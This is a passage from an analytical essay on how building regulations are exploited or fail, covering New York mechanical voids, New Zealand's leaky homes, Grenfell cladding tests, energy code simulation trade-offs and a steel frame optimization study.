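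The original tests were confidential, so Park and colleagues used data from a model standing in open terrain, without neighbouring buildings or Citicorp's wedge-shaped top. They also chose the sizes of the steel members. Their study therefore compares wind directions for this shape of tower but does not test the joints as built. Those joints had changed during construction, when the steel fabricator offered a $250,000 credit to replace welds with weaker bolts. NIST concluded only that if the tower was safe in straight-on winds, it was also safe in diagonal winds, whether its braces were bolted or welded.

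In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh later used the original wind-tunnel results to explain the alarm. These results too showed that straight-on winds did more to overturn the tower. But 1970s computers could not calculate the force in each brace from moment to moment. LeMessurier appears to have added the full effects of wind on two adjacent sides, as if both loads were steady and peaked together. This doubled the calculated force in some braces. The two loads actually fluctuate and peak at different times.

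Duthinh also points out that the current American standard applies only 75% of each load when the two act at once. This is weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary than it seems, because a brace that both loads stress equally would still carry 1.5 times the force of one load alone. That conclusion therefore depends mainly on NIST's simulations.

Citicorp is therefore a poor example of a silent rule. The code covered winds from every direction, and the dispute is about whether an engineer's simplified calculation was adequate for an unusual structure. The code's drafters had given that problem some thought. For buildings over 300 feet or with irregular framing, designers needed the commissioner's approval to use certain simplified assumptions about how the frame shares wind loads. That clause deals with rigid frames and may not have applied to Citicorp's braces, but requiring a person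 to review the design is one way to handle unforeseen structural forms.

The mechanical voids are a better example of an unforeseen form. The Planning Commission said they were never intended under the Zoning Resolution, which had no height limit for mechanical floors, probably because nobody expected a 190-foot one. The three kinds of loophole therefore overlap. Drafters often leave a quantity uncounted, or a definition loose, because it made no difference in any building they had seen.

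### Legitimate use or loophole?

Developers can object that they used these exemptions as the law allowed. A city that exempts plant rooms or balconies should expect developers to build them, and developers make expensive decisions based on the published text. The Real Estate Board of New York took a moderate version of this position. In *Testimony of the Real Estate Board of New York*, its vice president, Gerhards (2019), said the board was not defending excessive spaces but wanted limits based on good engineering practice.

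The objection is fair against any argument that treats profit as proof of abuse. Hong Kong's concessions were meant to be profitable so that developers would use them. A more useful test is whether the designer would have built the feature the same way if it had brought no extra height or floor area.

The evidence leaves little doubt that New York's tallest mechanical voids were there for the views. The city's planners knew from the 80-odd towers how much mechanical space similar buildings usually have. Engineers testified that a residential building was very unlikely to need a mechanical space taller than about 30 to 35 feet, so a 30-foot plant room could be explained by mechanical need. The planners also looked at city-led affordable housing projects, which have much less to gain from selling views, and found that they grouped their mechanical floors at intervals of about 90 feet for efficiency.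 Many of the voids, by contrast, were just above the 150-foot mark.

The evidence from Hong Kong is more mixed. The Development Bureau's own study found that concessions of up to 23% may be needed to provide most of the green and amenity features. The average in housing was well below that, so the averages do not show that developers were abusing the policy. The 10% cap was partly meant to reduce the "wall effect" of bulky buildings, so the government was also choosing between greener buildings and smaller ones. Measurements of energy use in flats with and without each feature would show which exemptions made buildings greener. Judging by the reported effects, bay windows would probably do badly.

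The department's long practice of accepting partial lots supports the developer's case at 200 Amsterdam Avenue, but the lot's 39-sided boundary is hard to explain except as a way to gain floor area. The history of the definition might show whether its drafters meant to exclude partial lots. It would also help to know what happened to the land added to the tower's lot. The limit has failed if another building counts the same land. If the land stays open and only the tower counts it, the wider area has no more floor space than the ratio allows, although more of that space is in one tower.

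The Citicorp tower shows why the height of a gap cannot settle whether it defeats the code's purpose. The tower's legs raise its offices by 114 feet, well within the range of the mechanical voids, and the open space beneath does not count as floor area either. When the Planning Commission declined to regulate open-air gaps, it named Citicorp among the buildings whose design such gaps had improved. The space under the tower made room for a church and a public plaza, whereas a sealed mechanical floor of the same height offers nothing to people on the street. But the amendment would also not count the space if a developer now raised apartments on 114-foot stilts just for the view.

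## How have buildings passed performance-based rules and failed in use?

The New York and Hong Kong developers exploited what their rules counted or left out, such as floor area and site boundaries. A performance-based rule leaves less to exploit because it specifies a result. If a rule forbids walls from letting in damaging water, a wall that does so breaks the rule whatever its shape. In the terms of the first section, R (the designs the text permits) is much closer to G (the designs that serve the purpose).

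The weak point is then C, the designs that get approved. Somebody has to decide whether a wall will keep water out before it is built, using a laboratory test, a calculation or an expert's opinion. These are proxies for the result, but they aren't in the text of the rule, so legislators are less likely to examine them. The people who want the approval often choose what to test, supply the data or pay the expert, so a bad building can be in C without being in R.

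### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building industry had complained about heavy-handed regulation since at least the late 1970s. After years of official reviews, Parliament passed the Building Act 1991, and a performance-based code took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* says the aim was to make building more innovative and efficient, mainly by allowing alternative solutions. The Act also let private certifiers compete with councils. According to May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), councils had to accept the certifiers' certificates, and the Act did not specify any inspections during construction.

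The code's clause on external moisture requires roofs and outer walls to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage parts of the building. This comes close to stating the purpose plainly, but it gives an official reviewing drawings very little to check. The Building Industry Authority, then the regulator, commissioned an inquiry into the leaks. The resulting *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found that the verification method for the windows, doors and cladding of houses was nine lines long, with most of those lines about a single test standard. The clause on structure, by contrast, came with detailed recipes and criteria. The inquiry heard that officials therefore checked structure more, because they knew what to look for.

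From the mid-1990s, a style of house based on Mediterranean designs became popular. These houses had balconies enclosed by the outer cladding, a smooth skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene over a timber frame, and no eaves. Layton notes that the style allowed a larger house on an expensive plot. Hunn and colleagues list planning limits on plot ratio and yard distances among the pressures that inadvertently favoured particular building styles. Zoning rules may therefore have contributed to a failure under the building code.

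New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drives much of its heavy rain into cracks and joints. These houses often had no drainage cavity behind the cladding, so water that got in could not drain. From 1995 the framing was often untreated timber, which rots quickly when wet.

### How the walls were approved

The acceptable solutions barely covered the new claddings, so builders used the claddings as alternative solutions. Few councils or certifiers had the expertise to judge alternative solutions, and most relied on appraisals, which were technical opinions that suppliers obtained for their products. The main appraiser was the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ).

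BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether rain could get through them. The appraisals they reviewed did not refer to the standard weathertightness test, even in their bibliographies, and people they interviewed complained that appraisals relied heavily on suppliers' trade literature. Recent certificates stated that a product would "meet, or contribute to meeting" the code if it was correctly designed, installed and maintained. The inquiry considered that this wording cancelled any assurance the certificate gave.

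The word "contribute" matters because the walls leaked mostly where products met. Rain will enter between a waterproof panel and a waterproof window if the builder leaves out the flashing, a strip that leads water away from the joint. The inquiry found cases with little or no flashing. Even an accurate appraisal of the panel alone could therefore give almost no information about whether the wall would leak.

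The Act offered a more demanding route, in which the Building Industry Authority could accredit a product and councils then had to accept it. By 2002 the Authority had granted 11 accreditations, none of them for cladding. Some cladding suppliers had applied without enough supporting information and did not pursue their applications. Manufacturers told the inquiry that accreditation was slow and costly and brought no commercial benefit. They were right about the lack of benefit, since councils already accepted appraisals. The market settled on appraisals, which were easier to obtain.

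May describes a similar choice between officials. Developers could build where the council was lenient, then choose either the council or a private certifier to approve the work. May says this led to a race to the bottom in approval standards, especially for alternative designs. The account relies on official reports and other secondary sources, and the inquiry found little difference between the performance of councils and certifiers, though competition may have lowered the standards of both. Comparing leak rates in similar buildings under strict and lenient authorities would test the claim better than interviews can.

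### Why it took years to notice

Rot inside a wall can't be seen from the street and usually can't be seen from inside the house. Hunn and colleagues saw large parts of frames that had rotted within two years of construction, but many owners found out much later. Some owners had reason to keep quiet, because publicity could lower the value of their homes. Most lawsuits were settled, many confidentially, so information that could have warned other builders stayed private. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, add that a builder who did see a leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting the whole design.

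*Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose systemic defects came to light about 24 years later, in 2024. Some structural parts had decayed so badly that residents had to be kept away from them. One unit had sold for $850,000, and the next sale brought about $420,000. Mosley multiplies the difference by 61 to get a loss of $26.2 million, a rough figure because it depends on a single sale.

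The early cost estimates were far too low. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues assumed that half of the apartments with this kind of cladding would need repairs at $20,000 each, for a total of $120 million to $240 million over a decade of building. Some people told them that even this was excessive. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 42,000 dwellings built between 1992 and 2008 had failed (range 22,000 to 89,000). It put the cost of repairs and related transactions at NZ$11.3 billion, or about $269,000 per dwelling. The later estimate covers a longer period and includes houses as well as apartments, but its estimated cost per home is still more than ten times the earlier figure.

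Layton warns against treating the $11.3 billion as the cost of the 1991 reform. That figure is in 2008 prices, and equals $5.6 billion in 1991 prices. The money was also spent over many years, and some houses would have leaked under the old rules. Zuccollo and Hensen report that, after such adjustments, Layton arrives at a net cost of about $1.4 billion, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset. This is the gain the reform needed to break even, and the calculation does not show that the building industry achieved it.

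### Was the performance-based rule to blame?

Zuccollo and Hensen give other causes of the leaks more weight than the switch from prescriptive rules, which many accounts blame. The industry adopted the Mediterranean style and untreated timber separately, for different reasons. The style did away with the eaves that had kept rain off the walls, and the untreated timber replaced treated timber, which could survive some damp. Few people asked what would happen to a house that had neither protection, and even those who warned about individual changes did not foresee that the combination could ruin a building. The industry had also forgotten earlier cladding failures and paid little attention to foreign ones.

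Hunn and colleagues found evidence that some leaks came from what they call "multiple minimum standards", where several parts of a building each met only the minimum and left no redundancy. This is much like the optimized structures described earlier, where separate checks missed an interaction. Traditional builders assumed that some water would get past the outer skin and provided a way for it to drain. No rule needed to mention this drainage while everybody built it.

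May also doubts that performance-based regulation was the origin of the problem, because similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. May thinks New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but would have caught them before they became a crisis. Canada's experience supports the claim about leaks better than the claim about catching them early, because a prescriptive code evidently did not guarantee an early warning there. Vancouver halted most use of one type of cladding in January 1996, after three years of trying to fix the problem with revised guidelines, and by then the damage was extensive. Hunn and colleagues quote an estimate of 50,000 affected units in Canada, more than PricewaterhouseCoopers' central figure for New Zealand.

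Two other observations are evidence against blaming the rule itself. Companies that built many houses from tried and tested designs generally did not have the leaks, although they worked under the same code. Leaks have also continued under stricter regulation. Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the regime introduced in 2004 as still performance-based but more conservative, yet BRANZ (2020) cites several studies that found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old.

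The walls probably failed because the performance-based rule allowed new designs and the approval system didn't establish whether they worked. Deliberate gaming seems to have played a small part. Cost-cutting was common, but builders told the 2002 inquiry that drainage and proper flashings would have added little to the price of a house, and people who knowingly exploit a gap in a rule usually save more than that. Better explanations are ignorance and a chain of subcontractors in which nobody was responsible for the whole wall.

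The people who approved and built the walls also had limited reason to worry about whether they would last. New Zealand councils are jointly liable with builders and designers, so they must cover the share of any party that cannot pay. Many building companies no longer existed by the time their houses rotted, so councils often paid most of the bill, and the government later offered to share the cost of repairs with them. Owners cannot sue anyone ten years or more after the faulty work. Mosley argues that this limit rewards claddings that last ten years, although the frame behind them should last much longer.

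### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread from a kitchen to the outer walls of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and 72 people died. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), a volume of the public inquiry's final report, repeats the inquiry's earlier finding that the main cause of the flames' rapid spread was the panels builders had added to the outside during a refurbishment. Each panel was a 3-millimetre sheet of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two half-millimetre sheets of aluminium.

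Those panels were subject to a regulation, official guidance and test standards, which are easily confused. The regulation, requirement B4(1), was performance-based and required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. The official guidance, Approved Document B, described ways of meeting the requirement and accepted a rating called Class 0 for the outer surface of a tall building's walls. The tests behind Class 0, parts 6 and 7 of British Standard 476, expose a small specimen to heat and measure how much it adds to the fire and how far flame travels across its face.

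The Inquiry concluded that Grenfell's walls did not comply with B4(1), so the tower was another building in C but not in R. English guidance lacks the legal force of a New Zealand acceptable solution, so a designer could follow it and still break the regulation. In practice, though, a product with the right rating appeared to comply.

A panel with a plastic core could achieve Class 0 because the rating was about the surface. In a small test, the flame meets aluminium, which does not burn and shields the plastic for a while. A large fire on a building can melt the aluminium or get in at the edges of the panel. Because the face and core behave so differently in a fire, Class 0 was a poor proxy for these panels, though a reasonable one for a uniform solid board.

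### Test results for other panels

A more basic problem was that the Class 0 results for the panels at Grenfell came from different products. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the Grenfell panels as Reynobond 55 PE. In January 1997, a British laboratory had tested an earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, and its results qualified for Class 0. The two panels had similar dimensions, but their coatings differed and their cores were different types of polyethylene. The laboratory stated in its report that the results applied only to the specimens it had tested.

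In July 2006 Arconic's UK sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues by email that the 1997 certificate did not cover the panels they were selling. He admitted that the company had given customers certificates for the wrong products to see whether that would satisfy them. Arconic responded by asking the laboratory to test two more panels, Reynobond 33 PE and a version of the 55 with a different core, labelled FR. It apparently arranged no test of the 55 PE, although it knew British buyers almost always chose polyethylene (PE) cores.

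Claude Wehrle of Arconic defended the use of these results by arguing that Reynobond 33 PE had met the Class 0 requirements and that Reynobond 55 PE, which had thicker aluminium and proportionally less plastic, should do at least as well. The argument is not absurd, since engineers often reason from one product to a similar one, but nobody at Arconic could point to an analysis that supported it, and Moore-Bick and colleagues rejected it. They also note that Wehrle left both the 1997 and 2006 tests off a list of relevant certifications that he sent to a colleague two weeks after the fire.

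Arconic had better evidence from a test of the actual product. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested Reynobond 55 PE under the European system, both as a flat panel fixed with rivets and as a "cassette", a panel folded into a shallow tray and hung on hidden rails. Grenfell's builders used the cassette form. According to the Inquiry, these tests showed clearly how the product would react to fire, and Arconic knew that it could not rely on the earlier results for other panels.

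Instead of this history, customers saw a certificate for Reynobond 55 PE, issued in January 2008 by the British Board of Agrément, a commercial body that certifies building products. In April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor to support the use of the panels at Grenfell, and the contractor passed it to the main contractor and the architects. Each of them could treat it as an independent check that someone else had carried out.

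The evidence about what Arconic's staff were thinking is incomplete because three current or former employees, including Wehrle, refused to give oral evidence. They cited a French law that restricts the disclosure of commercial information to foreign proceedings. The Inquiry still had their written statements and the company's emails, which Moore-Bick and colleagues say were enough for clear conclusions. The 2006 email is unusually direct evidence because in it the supplier's own salesman describes the difference between what the certificate covered and what the customer was buying. The leaky-building inquiry never found evidence of this kind.

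### Would a bigger test have been enough?

Britain also had a large-scale fire test, BS 8414, in which a laboratory builds a complete section of wall several storeys high and lights a fire at its base. The result is judged against criteria in another document, BR 135. The large-scale test comes much closer to the purpose of B4(1) than a test of a small specimen does, because it includes the joints and the cavity behind the panels.

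But the result of such a test applies only to the wall tested, with its particular panels, insulation, fixings and fire barriers, whereas manufacturers sell components. A company can test its insulation with parts that resist fire well, then sell it for use with parts that do not. Even if every measurement is accurate, the company misleads buyers when it markets the insulation as suitable for tall buildings because one wall containing it passed.

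Moore-Bick's Inquiry examined the marketing of two insulation products, Celotex RS5000 and Kingspan K15. Builders used very little K15 on Grenfell Tower, but the Inquiry studied it closely because the way Kingspan tested and marketed it "created conditions that encouraged unethical practices" in the supply of insulation for high-rise buildings. One supplier's doubtful claim put pressure on competitors to make similar claims.

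Even an honest pass would not have shown that the cladding was safe for Grenfell Tower. Grange (2024), in a barrister's summary of the Inquiry's findings, lists the limited relevance of BS 8414 and BR 135 alongside the excessive reliance on small tests such as Class 0. At the time of the fire, Grenfell had a "stay put" policy, under which people in other flats were to remain at home during a fire. The Inquiry concluded that such a building cannot tolerate any significant spread of fire beyond the flat where it starts. Meeting that requirement depends on the particular building and the people in it, whereas a laboratory test compares walls in a standard fire. A wall could therefore pass the test and still be unsafe for a building whose residents had been told to stay inside. The government has changed the rules for cladding since the fire, but a good test result still does not establish that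 a building is safe.

### Energy ratings and energy bills

Energy certificates build expert judgment into a calculation. An assessor records a home's size, walls, windows and heating system, and software estimates the energy it would need under standard assumptions about weather and occupants. The result puts the home in a lettered band, which can affect its price. English landlords also generally cannot let a home rated below E, so a single point near a boundary may be worth a lot of money.

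One way to look for manipulation is to count how many certificates have each score. Without any special effort to reach a boundary, the counts should change smoothly from one score to the next. In England, band C starts at 69 points. Suppose that the smooth pattern predicts 1,000 homes at 68 and 1,000 at 69, but the register contains 800 and 1,200. This pile-up on the favourable side is called bunching, and here it amounts to 20% more homes than expected at 69. (The counts are invented.)

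Bunching shows that people respond to the boundary, but it does not show how. An owner whose home scores 67 may insulate the loft and raise the score to 69, which is the purpose of the policy. An assessor may instead reach 69 by entering a generous guess for a wall whose construction nobody can see. To tell these cases apart, an auditor could send a second assessor who does not know the first score, or check whether homes just above the boundary have records of recent work. If a few assessors account for most of the excess, gaming is a more likely explanation, although some of them may simply work for landlords who are renovating.

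Energy meters seem to offer a more direct check. In practice, measured use often differs from the calculated figure, a difference known as the energy performance gap, and much of it has nothing to do with dishonesty. Take an invented house with a calculated heating demand of 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year, on the assumption that the occupants keep it at 21°C while the average temperature outside is 7°C. They actually keep it at 18°C. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between inside and outside, so the expected use falls to:

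20,000 × (18 − 7) / (21 − 7) ≈ 15,700 kWh

If the meter shows 14,000 kilowatt-hours, the occupants' habits explain about 4,300 of the missing 6,000. The other 1,700 may come from an unintentional error in the model. For example, the software may overestimate how much heat old brick walls lose.

If an assessor inflates a rating by making a home look more efficient than it is, its metered energy use should be higher than the certificate predicts. This home uses less than predicted, so the gap gives no sign of an inflated rating. Its low use may still be a sign of hardship. If the family keeps the house at 18°C because they cannot afford more heating, insulation might make them warmer without reducing their bills by much.

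The energy case is easier to correct than the other two, because a year of meter readings costs little and is available while the owner and the assessor can still be found. Checking the New Zealand buildings meant opening up their walls, and nobody can run a trial fire in an occupied tower. But a meter measures the building and its occupants together, so a regulator who replaced the calculation with the meter reading would reward landlords for choosing tenants who are rarely at home.

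## Which kind of rule holds up better under optimization?

Past failures cannot show which kind of rule holds up better, because New York's towers and New Zealand's leaky houses differed in much more than the kind of rule they had to meet. A fairer comparison is to have one optimizer design the same building under each kind of rule, then test all the designs in the same way. Akchurin, Ádány and colleagues did this in *System Reliability of Structural Steel Frames* for 22 steel frames up to 40 storeys tall.

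The study compared member-based methods with whole-frame methods. A member-based method checks each beam and column separately and counts the frame as having failed when its first member fails. A whole-frame method simulates the frame under rising load and checks only whether the frame as a whole can carry the required load. Member checks resemble prescriptive rules because they set a requirement for every part, whereas a whole-frame check sets one only for the complete frame. Neither method is strictly prescriptive, though, since both test strength rather than specify beam sizes.

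### The lightest frame that passes

For each frame and method, a genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random assignments of standard steel sections to the beams and columns. It combined and altered the better designs over many generations until they converged on the lightest passing design it could find. Akchurin and colleagues minimized weight to expose the lowest reliability that each method allows. Counting other costs, such as fabrication, would have led to stronger frames and hidden that lower limit.

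They then estimated how likely each design was to collapse within 50 years by running 10,000 simulations per design, randomly varying the loads, the strength of the steel, and the size and straightness of the members. The table compares the methods, with weight savings measured against the Direct Analysis Method, which American engineers use most. For ordinary buildings designed on a performance basis, the American loading standard recommends a reliability index (β) of 3.0.

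| Method | Checks | Average weight saved | Average β | Lowest β | Frames with β of 3.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Analysis | each member | – | 3.72 | 2.85 | 20 of 22 |
| Advanced Elastic Analysis | each member | 1% | 3.67 | 2.71 | 18 of 22 |
| Advanced Inelastic Analysis | whole frame | 16% | 2.91 | 2.60 | 7 of 22 |
| Direct Design, factor 0.85 | whole frame | 14% | 3.14 | 2.88 | 16 of 22 |
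| Direct Design, factor 0.90 | whole frame | 16% | 2.90 | 2.57 | 7 of 22 |

These figures are for designs in which gravity and wind loads rose together. When the researchers applied gravity first and then wind, the whole-frame methods saved 15 to 17%.

On average, the member-based methods held up better. A β of 3.72 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and a β of 2.91 to about 1 in 550. Much of the weight saved by whole-frame methods came from giving up reliability above the target, so Akchurin and colleagues are only partly right that these methods save weight by placing material more efficiently and not by sacrificing safety. Still, one frame designed with the 0.85 factor was 8% lighter than its member-based counterpart and slightly more reliable.

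Although the averages differed, the worst frame under the usual member-based method had a β of 2.85, about the same as the worst under Direct Design with the 0.85 factor. The best member-based frame had a β of 5.33, a failure probability of roughly 1 in 20 million. Member checks therefore left a large surplus of strength in some frames and none in others, and a regulator could not have told which were which from the pass results alone. An optimizer free to choose the type of frame as well as the sections would probably favour types with little surplus, since surplus strength usually means extra steel.

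### Where the surplus comes from

A single beam shows why a frame can be stronger than its member checks suggest. Suppose a steel beam of length L is fixed rigidly at both ends and carries an even load of w per metre. The bending is greatest at the ends, where it equals wL²/12. If M is the most bending the beam can resist, the ends yield when:

w = 12M / L²

A member check stops here. But yielded steel does not let go. The ends continue to resist with the same force while they rotate, and the middle of the beam takes the additional load. The beam collapses only when the middle yields as well, at:

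w = 16M / L²

The beam can therefore carry a third more than the load at which its ends yield. Engineers call this shift of load from yielded parts to other parts "redistribution". A beam that only rests on its supports has no reserve like this, because it collapses as soon as the middle yields. The benefit also varies between frames, and in three of the 22, every method produced a design of the same weight.

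Member checks understated the danger in the earlier example of ten members in series. They overstate it for a frame that can redistribute its loads, because such a frame survives the failure of a single member.

The reserve depends on joints that hold while the steel beside them yields. Akchurin and colleagues modelled every joint as perfectly rigid or perfectly hinged and did not check whether any would break. A joint that snaps cannot keep resisting while the load moves elsewhere, so the frame behaves more like the chain. Their algorithm also could not change a frame's layout. An optimizer that can change the layout might remove the members that provide alternative load paths, as truss optimization tends to do.

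### A factor that nobody had calibrated

On the strength side, the Advanced Inelastic Analysis Method gets its safety margin only from multiplying the steel's stiffness and yield strength by 0.90 before the simulation. The commentary to the American steel specification assumes this factor is conservative, but no one had calibrated it with a reliability analysis of whole structures. After the algorithm removed the spare steel, 15 of the 22 frames had a reliability index below 3.0.

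Akchurin and colleagues then repeated the optimization with a factor of 0.85. The average β rose to about 3.15, which cut the corresponding probability of failure to roughly a third of its previous value. The frames became 3.4% heavier but were still 13 to 14% lighter than those from the usual method. The Direct Design Method had come closer to the target from the start. It reduces the frame's calculated strength by a separate factor of 0.85, which earlier researchers had already calibrated.

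A member-based code builds safety margins into many separate checks, so some margin remains if one check is too lenient. A whole-frame rule relies on a few numbers and on the quality of the simulation. This makes a mistake easy to correct once somebody has measured its effect, but until then every frame that an optimizer designs to the limit is less safe.

The study also left out limits on how far a frame may sway or sag. These limits often require more steel than strength requirements do, so real frames would usually be heavier and safer than the ones the algorithm found. Akchurin and colleagues therefore describe their reliability indices as lower bounds, which is too strong because weak joints could make a real frame less reliable than its simulation. The reliability test also used the same general kind of simulation as the whole-frame methods, so both the design check and the test missed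 anything such simulations omit, such as a bad weld.

### Two paths through an energy code

Most American energy codes let a designer choose between prescriptive and performance-based rules for the same building. The national model for commercial buildings is Standard 90.1, published by ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers. On its prescriptive path, each component has to meet its own limit, such as a minimum thickness of insulation or a maximum lighting power. On the simulation path, a component may miss its limit if others do better than theirs, provided that:

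energy cost of the proposed design ≤ energy cost of the reference building

The reference building is a virtual version of the design, with the same weather and hours of use but features set by the code's modelling rules. Some codes compare energy use or carbon emissions instead of cost. Karpman and Rosenberg report in *Performance-Based Code Compliance* (2021) that most projects still take the prescriptive path but large buildings often use simulation. One Seattle participant in their research estimated that 5% of projects used the simulation path but accounted for 40 to 50% of the permitted floor area.

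Buildings that follow the prescriptive path can differ widely in how much energy they use. In *Prescriptive Codes and Implications for Building Energy Use Variation*, Curtz, Madison and colleagues ran 160,704 simulations of offices, shops and apartment blocks in four climates. They held operating schedules constant, and every design only just met the prescriptive requirements of the 2022 standard. The worst designs used 1.6 to 2.2 times as much energy as the best of the same type in the same climate. For instance, an electric resistance heater and a heat pump can each meet the limit for its own category, although the heat pump needs much less electricity to deliver the same heat. In New York's climate, median energy use was 36% higher in shops that used the highest display-lighting allowance tested than in shops with no display lighting.

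The results from Curtz and colleagues show how widely a search could range without breaking any rule. They don't show which designs a developer would choose to save money, because the study gave every combination equal weight and did not price them.

The simulation path limits total energy use, but it allows trades between parts of a building that age very differently. In *Can High-Performance Equipment Lead to a Low-Performance Building?*, Jonlin, Thornton and Rosenberg describe a review of 16 Seattle projects, ten residential and six office. Most of the residential buildings had walls that lost more heat than the prescriptive limit allowed, and half had more window area than the standard 30% of the wall. Better fans, boilers and water heaters made up the difference in the simulation. The buildings had large windows because buyers and tenants wanted views.

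A trade like this can be fair in the first year but unfair later. Jonlin and colleagues describe a building with R-30 roof insulation and an air conditioner rated 14, both at the code minimum. A second building has R-20 insulation and compensates with an air conditioner rated 17. Twenty years later, both owners replace their air conditioners, and by then 17 may be the legal minimum. If so, the buildings will have equally good equipment, but the second will still have a third less roof insulation, which a comparison of one year's energy use doesn't take into account.

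The Seattle designers did not use all the leeway the path allowed. Their projects beat the reference building by an average of 15.7%, when Washington's code required only 7%. Simulations of a typical mid-rise apartment block suggest how much window area a more determined search could offset with the remaining leeway. Savings of 20% on both water heating and the heating and cooling system were enough to offset windows covering 40% of the wall, and savings of 34% offset windows covering 70%.

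### How designers get an easier baseline

A simulated building can also pass because its reference building is inefficient. Jonlin and colleagues write that a savvy designer keeps a list of ordinary products that beat the code minimum. Gas boilers in new Seattle buildings were typically more than 92% efficient, but an old federal standard kept the legal minimum at about 80% and barred states from raising it. To supply 100 units of heat, the reference building's boiler burns 125 units of gas and the real one burns 109. The designer gets credit for a 13% saving from a boiler the owner would have bought anyway, and can use that credit to add more glass.

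A building on the prescriptive path would probably have the same boiler but would need better walls. The building approved by simulation therefore uses more energy, although the code treats it as equal to a code-minimum building. A mistake in the modelling rules also gave extra credit to designs with small local fans. Their reference building had a central ducted system, whose fans use about two and a half times as much energy. Washington State began amending its code to correct this.

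The design can also change the baseline it is compared with. PNNL, a US government laboratory that works on energy codes, distinguishes between dependent baselines, which copy choices such as the type of heating system from the proposed design, and independent baselines, which set those choices in advance. As an invented example, suppose a building that just meets the code uses 100 units of energy with heating system A and 70 with system B. Under a dependent baseline, a design with system A that uses 98 units passes and a design with system B that uses 72 fails. Under an independent baseline of 80, the design with system A would fail and the one with system B would pass.

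An independent baseline rewards some good choices that a dependent one ignores, but not all of them. In the version PNNL describes, the reference building still copies the design's shape and number of floors. A sprawling building with a lot of outside wall is therefore compared with an equally sprawling one, and the test doesn't penalize its shape.

Applicants may also get to choose the test, because American model codes contain three simulation methods with different rules. Karpman and Rosenberg say applicants can "path shop" for the most lenient. They quote an energy modeller who said architects and engineers shop around for a consultant who can get a project to qualify, which rewards those who "successfully and consistently game the system". Another participant recalled examining three Florida buildings and finding that their energy models did not match their designs at all. Those buildings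 were in C but not in R, since a design cannot legally comply through a model of a different building. These comments come from consultations with more than 70 people in the field and do not show how common such practices are.

### Backstops

ASHRAE responded by limiting trade-offs that involve a building's envelope, meaning its outer walls, windows and roof. Karpman (2019), in *Envelope Backstop Methodology*, told the committee responsible for Standard 90.1 that its simulation paths allowed unlimited trade-offs between the envelope and equipment with a much shorter life. The proposed method calculated the envelope's performance with all other systems set to standard values, so an efficient boiler could no longer make up for a thin wall.

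According to Glass Magazine, the resulting rule lets the envelope perform up to 15% worse than the baseline in apartment blocks, hotels and dormitories, and up to 7% worse in other buildings. The design must also pass the whole-building comparison. Designers can still offset large windows with thicker insulation elsewhere in the envelope.

A loose backstop does more to limit future designs than existing ones. Jonlin and colleagues report that a cap of 25% on extra heat loss would have allowed every modelled design in the Seattle review. It would have stopped only buildings with much more heat loss, such as those that might result from a search for the maximum amount of glass. A cap can also become a target, because developers who want glass have good reason to use the whole 15%. A regulator should set the number on the assumption that many will.

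Jonlin and colleagues also discuss correcting the score itself. If the envelope lasts about 40 years and other systems about 20, the calculation could count the energy effect of a weak envelope twice. This addresses the cause of the unfair trade, whereas a cap only limits the damage. The two would work together, since the weighting requires larger energy savings elsewhere to offset a weak envelope and the cap rules out the worst trades. Either change would take time to reach building sites, because states and cities typically adopt new editions of the standard one to eight years late, according to Facilities Dive.

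### The same fire, different engineers

Fire engineers often have to choose the conditions of the test as well as the design. A common assumption is that a fire's heat output grows with the square of time:

heat output = α × t²

A fire with what engineers call a "medium" growth rate reaches about one megawatt after 300 seconds. A "fast" fire, whose growth coefficient α is four times as large, reaches the same output in 150 seconds. Suppose a room becomes deadly at one megawatt and people need 200 seconds to leave. The same room passes with the medium fire and fails with the fast one.

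Engineers working from the same facts can reach widely different answers. Before researchers set fire to a furnished flat in a Glasgow tower block in 2006, seven teams used the same detailed description to predict what would happen. Rein, Torero and colleagues (2009) compare the results in *Round-robin study of a priori modelling predictions of the Dalmarnock Fire Test One*. They report that the predictions varied widely and differed considerably from the measured fire.

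Those teams had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but a developer hiring an engineer does. Suppose that engineers' estimates of the time available for escape are normally distributed around a true value of 240 seconds, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and that people need 280 seconds to escape. About 84% of engineers would reject the design. If a developer consulted ten of them independently, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would accept it, even if everyone involved were honest.

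Fire in a furnished flat is hard to predict because its spread from one object to another depends on small details. Building codes usually avoid this problem by having the engineer assume a standard fire. Where a code also fixes most of the other inputs, as New Zealand's verification method does, a developer has much less to gain from choosing an engineer whose assumptions suit the design. But designers can then fit a building closely to the prescribed fires, so its safety depends on how well those fires represent real ones.

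### When to fix the feature and when to fix the result

Legal scholars have worked on a similar choice. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when somebody decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, a court or an official settles it later for each case. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the number of cases matters. Leaving aside differences in how well each one works, a rule is the cheaper choice when:

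number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

If working out a precise rule costs an extra $1 million and saves $2,000 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 500 uses. Thousands of ordinary offices need exits, which favours setting a limit in metres. Few buildings have a 20-storey atrium, so it makes more sense to judge each one separately.

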